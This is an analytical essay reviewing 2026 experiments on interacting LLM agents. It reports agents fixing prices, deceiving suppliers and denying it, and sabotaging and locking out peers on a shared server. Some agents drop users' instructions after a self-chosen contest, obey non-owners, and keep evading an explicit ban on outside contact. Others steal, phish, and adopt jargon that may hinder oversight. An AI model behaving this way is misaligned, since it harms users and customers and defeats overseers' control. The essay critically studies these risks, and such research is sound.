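Contagion requires one agent's messages to change what another believes or does. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes it from "mutation", in which an agent arrives at a forbidden strategy without having read about it, and "recovery", in which an affected agent recognises the problem and stops. The paper's hypothesis is that agents might rarely invent a harmful shortcut but readily follow one that another agent presents as its established plan.

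Whether such a shortcut spreads depends on how many others pick it up from each agent that adopts it. Suppose each adopting agent's messages reach 20 others. If 2% of readers adopt the shortcut, each agent passes it to 0.4 others on average, and an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches an average of only about 1.7 agents, including the first. If 10% adopt it, each agent passes it to two others on average, and the shortcut can spread through most of the group. A safeguard can therefore contain an outbreak without stopping every adoption, as long as each agent passes the shortcut to fewer than one other on average.

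This may be why Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), the team Anderson cites, found contagion easy to mitigate for now. Anderson gives no spread rates and suggests the result might partly reflect how hard it is to simulate realistic contagion. An idea a researcher writes for an experiment may be less catchy than one that emerges and survives among real agents. The finding is therefore mildly reassuring about the ideas the team tested, but it is weaker evidence about others.

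Filtering messages should work best when the harmful idea is visible in the text. Anderson also cites Weckbecker and colleagues (2026), who studied how traits spread through subliminal associations, where text nudges a model towards a trait without openly mentioning it. He thinks this would be much harder to filter or monitor, because someone checking the messages might find nothing wrong with them.

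*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) has the best measurements of how agents adopt a belief. The chance of adoption followed an S-shaped curve, which is typical of beliefs that spread through repeated exposure, where one source has little effect but several together are persuasive. The chance also depended on how plausible the claim was, how reliable the source seemed, and the agent's persona and existing beliefs. Beliefs spread further in clustered networks, where an agent's contacts are also connected to each other, so the agent is more likely to hear the same claim from several of them.

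Established beliefs were harder to remove than to prevent, so correcting a group early would be much easier than correcting it late. In a hypothetical case, a false claim might spread only once 30% of agents believe it, but then persist until fewer than 10% do.

The researchers could also make agents resistant in advance by giving them a simple prior belief. Depending on the prior, some agents readily accepted what others told them and some never did. This is a promising defence against a known false claim. But using it for all claims has the same drawback as suspicion, because a group whose members never accept anything from each other can't solve a hidden profile.

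## Experiments with shared work, markets and conflicting instructions

Agents that share a codebase, a queue or a market can interfere with each other without changing each other's beliefs. For example, one agent can overwrite another's work or take a competitor's customers. Much of the evidence on how the affected agents respond comes from Anthropic's August 2026 article, which also contains the lying-scout test.

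### Identical choices

In an early version of one experiment, Anthropic started 30 agents based on the same model at the same time and asked them to build a game. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of work in a shared codebase) named "mvp-game-loop". In more than one run of a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to make something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have shared what they had learned.

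The stories are the best evidence that agents can make identical choices just because they are alike, since agents in different runs presumably couldn't read each other's messages. The game builders probably had few messages to read either, because they all started at the same time. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different contexts and won't all be Claude.

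Similar agents are likely to act alike, but what they do may be good or bad. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Anthropic's agents played it repeatedly and could talk between rounds. They all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward.

Acting alike does particular harm when agents compete for something limited. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote background programs that each requested a slot 30 times per second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests. Just ten such programs would send that many requests in a little over two hours.

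Asking constantly helps an agent if the others ask only occasionally, but it helps nobody if they all do it. People do the same when concert tickets go on sale, so the incentive explains part of the result. The agents' similarity makes the problem worse because fewer of them hold back. Anthropic didn't publish how many jobs the system could have handled with an orderly queue, so it's unclear how much work the flood of requests prevented. Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on rules, but says this would depend on their prompts and on how readily the model collaborates.

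### Finding flaws and building games

With Mythos Preview, 45 agents that had a forum found 266 security flaws in open-source projects, while agents working independently found 21. This comparison overstates the benefit of teamwork because the team used 27 million tokens and the independent agents used 6.5 million. Also, about half of the flaws the team found were outside the core directories that the independent agents were told to search. Within those directories, Anthropic found the two methods comparable in flaws found per token.

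The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, and the team missed nine that the independent agents found. The team's agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. But unlike the independent agents, the team's agents could choose where to search, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of communication from the benefit of that choice. A fairer comparison would give independent agents the same choice and the same number of tokens.

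An agent that misses a flaw doesn't damage the other agents' work. Software projects are harder to share because their parts depend on each other. Anthropic compared five Claude models by having groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. It measured their coordination in two ways.

One measure was the share of pull requests that the group merged. A pull request is a proposal to add an agent's changes to the main version of the code. It often fails if another agent has changed the same lines in the meantime.

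The other measure was code sharing. If *w* is the share of a file that an agent wrote itself, then 1 − *w* is the share that others wrote. An agent's score is the average of 1 − *w* over its files, weighted by *w*:

code sharing = Σ w(1 − w) / Σ w

For example, if an agent wrote 80% of one file and 10% of another, its score is (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.28. An agent that shares no files with others scores 0.

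Agents in the Sonnet 4.6 groups and the Opus 4.6 groups worked on the same files as other agents in their group but merged few of their changes, especially in large groups. In groups of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, about 11 and 12 per agent, and both groups left most of them open. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged far more, but mainly because they rarely edited each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents combined a high merge rate with a relatively large amount of shared code.

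Agents can raise the merge rate by avoiding each other, so that rate alone would have been misleading. Neither measure assesses the quality of the product, which was poor. All the games were hard to learn, had baffling interfaces and ran at speeds that didn't suit human players.

Anthropic also tried three prompts: one that told agents to form teams, one that prescribed the types of team, and one that made a single agent the chief executive. The prompts made little difference, much like the team structures that Shen and colleagues compared. For this kind of work, the choice of model seems to matter more than how the agents are organised.

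### A price war and a price floor

Markets are different because customers benefit when sellers fail to cooperate. The Bertrand game is an economic model in which sellers of the same product each set a price and customers buy from the cheapest. Suppose three shops each pay 10 for an item, and 90 customers a day will pay up to 14.

| Prices | Daily profit |
|---|---|
| All three shops charge 14 | 120 each |
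| One shop charges 13.99, the others 14 | 359 for the cheaper shop, 0 for the others |
| All three charge 10.01 after a price war | 0.30 each |

A price floor of 14 is good for the shops and bad for the customers, but it is fragile because a shop earns almost as much from one day of undercutting as from three days of keeping to the floor. If undercutting starts a permanent price war, keeping to the floor pays only if the shops expect to trade for long enough. If the market has probability δ of opening again the next day, keeping to the floor is worth 120/(1 − δ) to each shop. This exceeds the 359 a shop earns by undercutting if δ is at least about 2/3. With eight shops, δ would have to be at least about 7/8, so a larger cartel is harder to hold together. As *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) notes, the folk theorem shows more generally that repeated games have equilibria in which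 players cooperate for the sake of later payoffs.

Anthropic put three to eight agents in a Bertrand pricing game with identical wholesale prices and had each maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by using a public board of listings.

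Competing shops with the same costs would also end up with matching prices, just above 10, so matching prices alone don't prove collusion. Prices above that level would be better evidence, but Anthropic didn't publish price levels for the version without a channel. An older study, *"Guinea Pig Trials" Utilizing GPT* (2023), reported them for two GPT-4 agents that could not communicate. The competitive price was 6, and a cartel would have charged 8. Over more than 800 rounds, the agents tried prices within that range, undercut each other a few times and settled at around 7. Repeated runs gave similar results.

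Economists call this tacit collusion, because the sellers keep prices high without an agreement. *Shall We Team Up* (2024) counts it only if prices stay close together and between the competitive and cartel levels for 200 rounds. Agents can do this with little information. In the two-seller test in *EconEvals* (2025), each agent learns only its own sales and profit and its competitor's last price, which is enough to notice and punish a price cut.

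*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) lists four things a cartel must do: agree on terms, monitor compliance, punish members who cheat, and control supply from outside the cartel. In Anthropic's game, the public board made monitoring easy, and an agent could punish a cheater by cutting its own price. The agents didn't have to control outside supply, because Anthropic set the number of sellers. In a real market, a newcomer could charge 13 and take every customer, so collusion was probably easier in the experiment than it would often be in practice.

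The instructions matter too, because a price floor is a sound strategy for an agent whose only goal is profit. *Collusion Risks* includes prompts that change the goal. One tells the pricing agent to avoid collusion and defines a cartel, and another makes a low long-run market price its top priority. Running Anthropic's game with these prompts would show how much of the collusion depends on the instruction to maximise profit.

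### Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI agents run businesses, has a longer and messier market game. In its solo test, *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and tries to end with as much money as possible. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email and trade with each other. According to Anderson, the Arena was almost the only test of interaction between agents in developers' system cards as of August 2026.

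According to the business news site Inc. Russia, the agents know that their rivals are AIs but see only human names for them, not which models they are. They can report each other to a management address. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes this channel as ineffective, because every report received the same automatic reply.

In a February 2026 simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel* reports that the model also steered competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it simulated months later. The models' behaviour varied widely in later rounds.

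| Models | Games | Collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 5 | Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, and GPT-5.5 never did |
| Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | 6 | Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in every game |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | 4 | None |

In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 a bottle for drinks that cost $1.50 wholesale. After the others agreed, it charged $2.14, which reduced its margin from 65 to 64 cents. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it matched the lower price the next day. Sol then complained to management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking the agreement, although Sol had broken it first. By Inc. Russia's count, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with competitors, while Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one.

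This is close to what the Bertrand game predicts, since customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 agreed to raise the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. When another seller broke the agreement, Opus 4.8 responded in the textbook way and threatened a price war unless the seller restored the agreed prices.

Fable 5 started cartels but finished behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which never joined one. A seller outside a cartel can gain by charging slightly less than its members, though GPT-5.5 may also have run its machine better.

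The size of the difference between models is uncertain. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also reports results from other business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to collude, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but the share of its emails about coordination was also more than twice as high.

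Changes between versions are easier to see. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, so a lack of offers from rivals can't fully explain the change from Opus 5. Training seems to influence this behaviour strongly, and Anderson reports that Anthropic traced earlier misconduct in the Arena to particular parts of Claude's training.

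The cartels disappeared in that round, but all three models still deceived suppliers, and Opus 5.5 did so in the solo test as well. It multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its old one had charged those amounts. This kind of deception clearly doesn't require a competing agent, so only the models' conduct towards rivals is good evidence about interaction between agents.

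### Whether the models were only playing

Models often realised that the market was simulated. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing it as market stabilisation. Opus 4.8 wondered whether another agent might report it for collusion, decided that the simulation allowed it, and went ahead.

This weakens the evidence, because people also lie in poker and board games without being dishonest in general. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replied that people can normally tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that current models can. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers regard the results as individual observations, not a firm basis for comparing how trustworthy models are.

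Both points seem right to me but incomplete, because what the models refused to do complicates the idea that the game was harmless.

Fable 5 lied and colluded but would not commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. If the model believed that nothing in a simulation counts, it should have found fraud acceptable too. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids the misconduct that is easiest to detect rather than the most harmful, but cautions against reading too much into one evaluation.

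### Three orders for one codebase

Agents can also come into conflict over an ordinary job, with no profit at stake. Anthropic told three copies of a model to move a program's back end, the part that runs on a server, from Python to a different language for each copy, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. All three worked on the same server, and at the start none of them knew about the others. Anthropic based the design on behaviour it had seen in real use, and ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

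The result was consistently what Anthropic calls a turf war. All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began sabotaging the others' work and protecting their own. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down competing ones, and disguised their code as another agent's.

An invented example shows how a misreading can lead to this. The Rust agent installs its version and later finds that a TypeScript version has replaced it. Both a colleague with different orders and a saboteur would do this, so the replacement is weak evidence of hostility. But the Rust agent restores its version and adds a script that removes any replacement. The TypeScript agent now sees its work repeatedly deleted. If it initially put the chance of sabotage at 10%, and a saboteur is ten times as likely as a colleague to use such a script, the chance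 rises to about 53%. If the TypeScript agent then locks the Rust agent out, the Rust agent also has stronger evidence of hostility, although both are only following orders.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent gave up |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a resolution |
| Not settled | The conflict never ended |

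Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. Anthropic says the older models behaved as they did because they repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals.

In many of the truces, agents worked out that the others had conflicting orders and weren't hostile. They removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon."

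The 98% figure measures only how the episodes ended. Mythos models often locked the others out first, then restored their access and agreed to a truce. On a real server, the lockout might cause damage before the models reach a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating, and can take forceful action more quickly.

Agents that make a truce can also fail the users who instructed them. At most one of three incompatible instructions can be carried out, and the users or their manager should choose which. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents instead held a tournament to see which programming language performed best. The Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught "metric shopping". The losing agents conceded gracefully and abandoned their instructions, so two users would get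 a back end in a language they hadn't asked for, chosen by a contest they didn't know about.

A truce in which every agent stops and asks a human could leave the program in Python for another day, but it would serve the users better. Anthropic's categories don't separate this kind of truce from a tournament, so the 98% figure doesn't show how often Mythos 5 left the decision to people. Anderson points out that developers face a related difficulty, because agents that resist exploitation may also be less willing to give up their current goal, which makes them harder to correct.

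### Simulated crises between states

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested escalation with much higher stakes by having eight copies of a model each lead a fictional country. Every turn, the copies chose from a list of actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested, which are now obsolete, escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs included nuclear strikes. The worst was a version of GPT-4 without the usual post-training, which suggests that post-training reduces this behaviour without removing it.

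Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put newer models in charge of opposing sides in a simulated nuclear crisis. Payne argues that earlier work on AI and nuclear strategy could only theorise about how such systems would reason, because it had no data on their decisions. The models in his study reasoned about what their opponents believed and sometimes signalled intentions they didn't act on. They used nuclear weapons, and threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. None of the models chose to give in or withdraw, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence.

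Payne also cites survey experiments with people, in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems may have been more credible because humans had less control over them. If the model on the other side responds to such a threat by escalating, the added credibility could make a crisis worse.

These simulations are weak evidence of what a model would do in a real crisis. The models played leaders in fictional contests, and their training data includes many stories and strategy texts in which such contests escalate. Neither study shows that facing another model caused the escalation. To test this, researchers would need to have the same models play against human experts with the same information and list of moves.

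### Prompts, copies and nobody to ask

The prompts explain some of the misconduct in these experiments, but not all of it. According to Futurism's headline, the vending-machine models were told to maximise profits at all costs, and it isn't surprising that some of them took this literally. But GPT-5.5 refused every cartel in the same market where Fable 5 started them all. The turf war is harder to blame on the prompt, because moving a program to another language is a routine request. The prompt's main fault was leaving out that anyone else was working on the server.

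Using copies of one model probably matters most for the branch names and the story titles. Collusion doesn't require copies, because the Arena's cartels included models from different developers. In the turf war, copies might fight longer because they are equally forceful, or make peace more easily because they find the same compromise fair. Anthropic could test this by giving the three orders to three different models.

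The absence of a human may be the most important factor in the turf war. This would be easy to test by having a person answer the agents' questions within a few minutes in half of the episodes and stay silent in the other half. If agents still sabotaged each other before asking the person, the problem would be their readiness to assume hostility. If they asked first, giving agents a way to reach their users would prevent much of the damage.

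In a similar test in the Arena, management would investigate reports and fine sellers that fix prices. Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude because it thought doing so was risky and probably against the rules, so fines would probably deter it. But fines might also lead agents to collude without leaving emails, as the pricing agents did when Anthropic took away their private channel.

Researchers could also test whether the turf war requires other agents. They could run one agent alone on the server and have a simple scheduled program restore the Python version every ten minutes. If the agent found and disabled the program just as aggressively, the behaviour would be a general response to obstacles, and a single-agent test could detect it before anyone deployed a group.

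## Agents living together for weeks: simulated towns and laboratory deployments

Anthropic's agents fought over their shared server for four hours at most. Three other projects have kept agents running together for weeks or longer, which gives the agents time to build up memories, habits and plans. These projects were less controlled, because the researchers changed the set-up along the way and never repeated a run.

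### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in February 2026 in which six agents each had their own virtual machine, email account, memory files and unrestricted command-line access. Four (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) ran on Kimi K2.5 and shared one chat server. The other two, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another. Each agent had an owner, but twenty AI researchers, whose job was to trick or break the agents, could also write to them.

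The software that connected the models to these tools, OpenClaw, sent each agent a "heartbeat" every 30 minutes by default, which was a prompt to go through a checklist and deal with anything that needed attention. This let the agents act without hearing from anyone, but people still initiated most of their actions. The agents kept asking for detailed instructions even after an owner had told them to work independently. The study therefore contains less evidence about agents living together than its duration suggests.

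One exchange between agents ran for at least nine days. An email problem from the same study suggests how this can happen. An agent told to check its email and respond when appropriate kept answering messages it had already answered, because nobody had told it when to stop. The researchers eventually restricted it to unread messages. That fix works with a human correspondent, who eventually stops writing, but two agents would keep going because each reply is a new unread message for the other. At one reply per heartbeat, they would send each other 864 messages in nine days, a slower version of the farewell loops in two-party talk.

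Doug and Mira show how agents can reinforce each other's reasoning, good or bad. An attacker posing as their owner claimed that the owner's credentials had been compromised. Both agents correctly rejected the message, but they verified it in a circular way, by relying on the thing in doubt, much like asking an account whether it has been stolen. Agreeing with each other did not expose the mistake, and because both ran on the same model, their agreement was weak evidence that they were right. If a thief had taken over the owner's account, the same reasoning could have led both agents to trust the thief with confidence.

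In another case, Doug noticed that people kept trying the same kind of manipulation and warned Mira. The two then negotiated a more cautious policy for such requests. Nobody had asked them to, which makes this the study's best example of agents helping each other resist a bad request. But Shapira and colleagues also report that messages between agents spread unsafe practices and libellous claims from one agent to another.

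Some of the failures involved only one agent. A researcher who wasn't Ash's owner asked Ash to keep a secret, and then to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so after some pressure it offered to reset its whole email account. It asked the researcher, not its owner, for confirmation twice, and then reset the account. A model that complies with requests from whoever writes to it would presumably comply with another agent's requests too.

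The researchers wanted to establish that certain failures can happen, for which one example is enough, and they didn't estimate how often agents fail. They also ignored OpenClaw's security advice, which is to keep people the owner doesn't trust out of the agent's chat channels.

### Memory in the AI Village

AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks what AI can do, started the AI Village more than a year ago with four agents that ran for two hours a day. The village now has 27 agents running for eight hours a day, according to Kozobarich (2026), in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The agents get a shared goal, such as reducing global poverty, setting up merchandise shops or giving each other therapy, and work on it for one to three weeks using a group chat, email and shared documents. Every few weeks they can choose their own goals.

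An agent in the Village takes one action at a time, such as a click or a chat message. After 40 actions it has to decide what to write in its memory file, and when the file gets too long, it writes a summary and continues from that. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the Village's agents, wrote, "Tomorrow, I will read my own memory and I will believe it." Agents keep their conclusions more reliably than their doubts when they rewrite their memories. In an invented example, "I pressed submit, but the page never loaded" becomes "I submitted the form". If a doubt like this has a 90% chance of surviving each rewrite, it has about a 35% chance of surviving ten.

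A single agent with a memory file would have this problem too, but other agents make it worse by copying. An agent that finds a gap in its memory sometimes fills it with a plausible invention, and Kozobarich warns that other agents can pick this up, document it and base decisions on it. If five agents have the same claim in their notes, it may look as though each checked it, even though they all got it from one source. Within a session, agents often catch their own mistakes by going back to their action logs. But after several summaries only the conclusion is left, and the next session starts from it.

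The agents have noticed the problem and try to solve it by leaving handoff notes, essays and poems for their future selves, and guides for newcomers. One guide, judging by its file name, is section 42 of an operations handbook and contains the lessons of day 323. But the agents don't direct newcomers to the guides, and they later rediscover lessons they had already written down. This still happens even though they can now search the Village's history. Kozobarich compares it with TerraLingua, a study in which agents could leave written artefacts in a simulated world. The artefacts made knowledge more stable only when later agents read and reworked them.

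Post-training may be part of the reason. Chat models get a lot of practice at writing helpful documents on request, but probably much less at looking for documents a colleague has already written. Observations from the Village can't confirm this, because its goals, members and tools have all changed over the year. Nobody can tell whether a change in the agents' behaviour came from the larger group, the newer models or a different task.

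### Eight towns with the same ten residents

Emergence AI, a New York start-up that develops agents, kept more of the conditions fixed. On 29 June 2026 it started eight simulated towns from the same state, with the same ten characters and a town hall, bank, library and police station in each. In seven towns, all ten characters ran on a single model, a different one for each town: Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Qwen 3.7 Max. The eighth town used a mix of models.

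The agents had more than 120 tools for moving around, talking, voting, running code and paying each other. They needed credits to top up their energy, and the simulation permanently deleted any agent whose energy stayed at zero for 24 hours. According to Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026), agents could earn credits through work that the community approved by vote, or steal them using the payment tool's theft mode. There was also a tool for arson. The availability of these tools makes the headlines about agents stealing and burning down a bank less surprising, although the agents themselves chose to use them.

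Most towns ran for 16 days and the mixed one for 21. The Grok town ended on the fourth day, after all ten residents ran out of energy.

Emergence published the results in September in its own report, *Emergence World 2*, without peer review. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes the company as a firm that helps small businesses build applications with AI. Emergence therefore has a commercial interest in the subject. Its own researchers also judged which acts were harmful and which messages made no sense.

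### Fraud and a false memo

The researchers left the towns alone for the first few days and then staged three attacks. The first was a phishing campaign that promised free credits to agents that ran some code. Agents in all seven surviving towns recognised the fraud and warned the others. Some of them used the malicious material anyway, and in a few cases agents saved it to long-term memory as useful technical information. One agent tried the link again about 46 hours after the attack ended. Exame (2026) reports that in one town all ten agents leaked information, transferred money and damaged databases, and that some recruited others.

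This is a more dangerous version of the Village's memory problem. An agent may recognize that a link is malicious and save it with a warning. If a later summary keeps the link but drops the warning, the agent's memory can expose it to the attack again.

On the tenth day, every agent received a forged memo in the name of the town's administration. According to the memo, human legislators were preparing to shut down advanced AI systems, including the town and its residents. None of the towns checked this before agents began to act on it. Inc. Russia gives timings for three of them:

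| Town | What the agents did after the memo arrived |
|---|---|
| Gemini | Passed a law to preserve their heritage after 78 minutes, then several constitutional amendments over five days, one of which abolished the central bank |
| DeepSeek | Checked the claim and published a denial after 2 hours 45 minutes |
| Claude | Published a denial after two days |

The memo reached all the agents at once from an apparent authority, so their initial belief in it wasn't contagion. The correction, however, had to spread from agent to agent, and it did so poorly. In the DeepSeek town, the false version kept circulating after the denial, and by the time the Claude agents published their denial, a set of ideas had grown up around the threat. This fits the earlier finding that it is harder to remove a group's established beliefs than to prevent them from forming.

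A constitutional amendment needed votes from at least 70% of living agents, so one gullible resident can't explain what happened in the Gemini town. But the residents were copies of one model reading the same memo, and ten copies that each believed it without influencing one another would also produce a large majority. Sending the memo to agents that live alone would show how much being in a group contributed to the result.

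### The Claude town's vow of silence

The agents in the Claude town were analysing their own economy when they concluded, without any attack prompting them, that they needed to contact people outside the simulation. They divided up the work, set up public channels and received replies from four real people.

The researchers tried to stop this with four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban on outside contact in the system prompt, but the agents kept their shared goal. When the researchers finally made the goal impossible to reach, the agents decided that more work on it would be pointless and together took a "vow of silence". Messages between them fell by about 81%, although they had instructions to keep working.

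The outreach arose unprompted, but the agents went silent in reaction to the researchers' interventions. In the farewell loops, a program had required a reply to every goodbye, whereas these agents could stop writing and mostly did.

The four failed restrictions matter more for safety than the silence does, because the people in charge of the agents set them. The restrictions may have failed because an agent given a new rule kept receiving messages about the plan from the nine others, who were still working on it.

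The amount of text in each model call could also explain why the agents ignored the ban. Across all the towns, the agents called their models more than 850,000 times and used nearly 50 billion tokens, or about 59,000 per call. A ban written in 100 tokens would make up less than 0.2% of an average call. A lone agent with the same goal and an equally long memory might have ignored the ban too.

### What one run can establish

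Emergence ran each town once, and according to Inc. Russia, the company warns that the results can't show how common any of these behaviours are. If something happens in the only run of a town, the exact 95% confidence interval for its probability is 2.5% to 100%. If it doesn't happen, the interval is 0% to 97.5%. Nearly every Claude town might end in a vow of silence, or only one in forty might, and the other towns might be just as prone to it.

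Having ten residents doesn't help much, because they read each other's messages and so aren't ten separate trials. A second run might also have gone differently, as often happened with El and colleagues' identical groups. Something odd was also more likely to happen in eight towns than in one. If each town had a 10% chance of a strange episode worth a headline, the chance of at least one would be 57%.

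An earlier run with older models offers a partial check. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, ran five towns for 15 days, and Donmez (2026), in *Grok-powered AI society collapsed in 4 days in experiment by Emergence AI*, gives the totals:

| Town, first run | Crimes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten agents survived |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All agents dead within a week |
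| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | All agents dead after about four days |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Ran for 15 days |

Gemini's town had 683 crimes in 15 days and Grok's had 183 in four, which is about 46 a day in each. The company described Gemini's town as the most disorderly, but its total was higher only because the town lasted longer. GPT-5-mini's agents committed almost no crimes but died because they didn't do what they needed to survive, so a low crime count isn't always a sign of a healthy town. The most consistent result across the two runs is that Grok's town collapsed on about the fourth day in each, even though the runs used different versions of the model.

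The mixed towns are the most direct test of whether an agent's partners affect its behaviour, and the two runs gave different results. In the first, Claude agents that had committed no crimes among copies of themselves turned to theft and coercion when they lived with other models. In the second, some agents that committed dozens or even hundreds of harmful acts a day among copies almost stopped in mixed company, though Grok's agents remained the most violent residents. Mixing models might plausibly improve or worsen behaviour, depending on the neighbours. But a mixed town has only ten residents, split among several models, so conclusions about Claude in mixed company may rest on two or three agents in one town.

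### Private vocabulary

Agents in the towns began to use expressions that nobody had taught them, and some caught on. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* gives the meanings and the number of uses for several of them:

| Expression | Town | Meaning | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ledger remembers who" | Mistral | past actions stay on the record | nearly 5,000 |
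| "cold read" | mixed | an independent check to settle a dispute | 1,472 |
| "name-first" | Claude | taking responsibility for a claim by putting one's name to it | 1,065 |
| "clean null" | GPT | a verified absence of a signal, used as evidence | 863 |

The researchers also estimated the share of messages whose meaning they couldn't determine. This share rose within the first days to about 55% in the Gemini town, 50% in the GPT town and over 40% in the Claude town. DeepSeek's agents reached about 20%, while Qwen's and Mistral's almost always stayed below 5%.

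New expressions and unreadable messages evidently don't go together. The most popular expression of all came from Mistral's agents, who used it about 300 times a day and remained easy to understand. Anyone can guess roughly what it means that the ledger remembers. It is much harder to guess what a DeepSeek agent meant by "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted". (Demurrage is a charge for leaving property or money idle.)

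In iDNES.cz's *AI si vytváří vlastní jazyk. Lidem může ztížit dohled nad jejím chováním*, the linguist Niall Curry suggests that agents may be trying to communicate more efficiently and save computing power. This could explain some clipped messages, but it doesn't fit an example from the same article, in which a Claude agent described "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". "Cold hands" were independent reviewers, and it would have taken fewer words to say that the paper had passed three independent reviews. Tony Thorne, who studies slang at King's College London, compares such talk to slang and professional jargon, which strengthen a group's sense of belonging and can make conversations harder for outsiders to follow.

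La Nación claimed in a headline that the agents had invented a language to keep humans out, and according to Barkley the researchers said that agents tried to conceal their activities. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, thinks the towns don't demonstrate an entirely new language or deliberate hiding. He has spent twenty years studying how conventions form and co-wrote the naming-game study with Ashery. Some messages were compressed, some used shared metaphors, and some contained technical jargon that didn't clearly refer to anything.

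If the jargon refers to nothing, some of the unreadable messages may have had no definite meaning. Agents that imitate each other's style could drift towards increasingly elaborate phrases, and the towns' talk would then be more like the cosmic poetry of two Opus 4 instances than like a code. The percentages can't distinguish meaningless phrases from a code, because they measure only whether the researchers understood the messages.

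*GlossoGen* (2026) makes a better case that agents can develop a working code. Elias Stengel-Eskin and Simon Kirby lead the project, according to Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026). The agents had to convey procedures to each other within a limited budget. One procedure was to sound a gentle tone near six faces at once for 12 seconds, starting from the left face, then let it fade and wait for a hum to settle. Agents in the most successful runs expressed this in an invented language, while those in the least successful runs used abbreviated English and ran out of budget.

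To measure how far messages had moved from English, the researchers calculated their perplexity under GPT-2, an old language model trained on English text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁))

N is the number of tokens in the message, and p is the probability GPT-2 gives each token given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 20 means that GPT-2 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Random letters would also score very high, so high perplexity alone isn't evidence that a message means anything. The agents' success at the task while using the code is better evidence.

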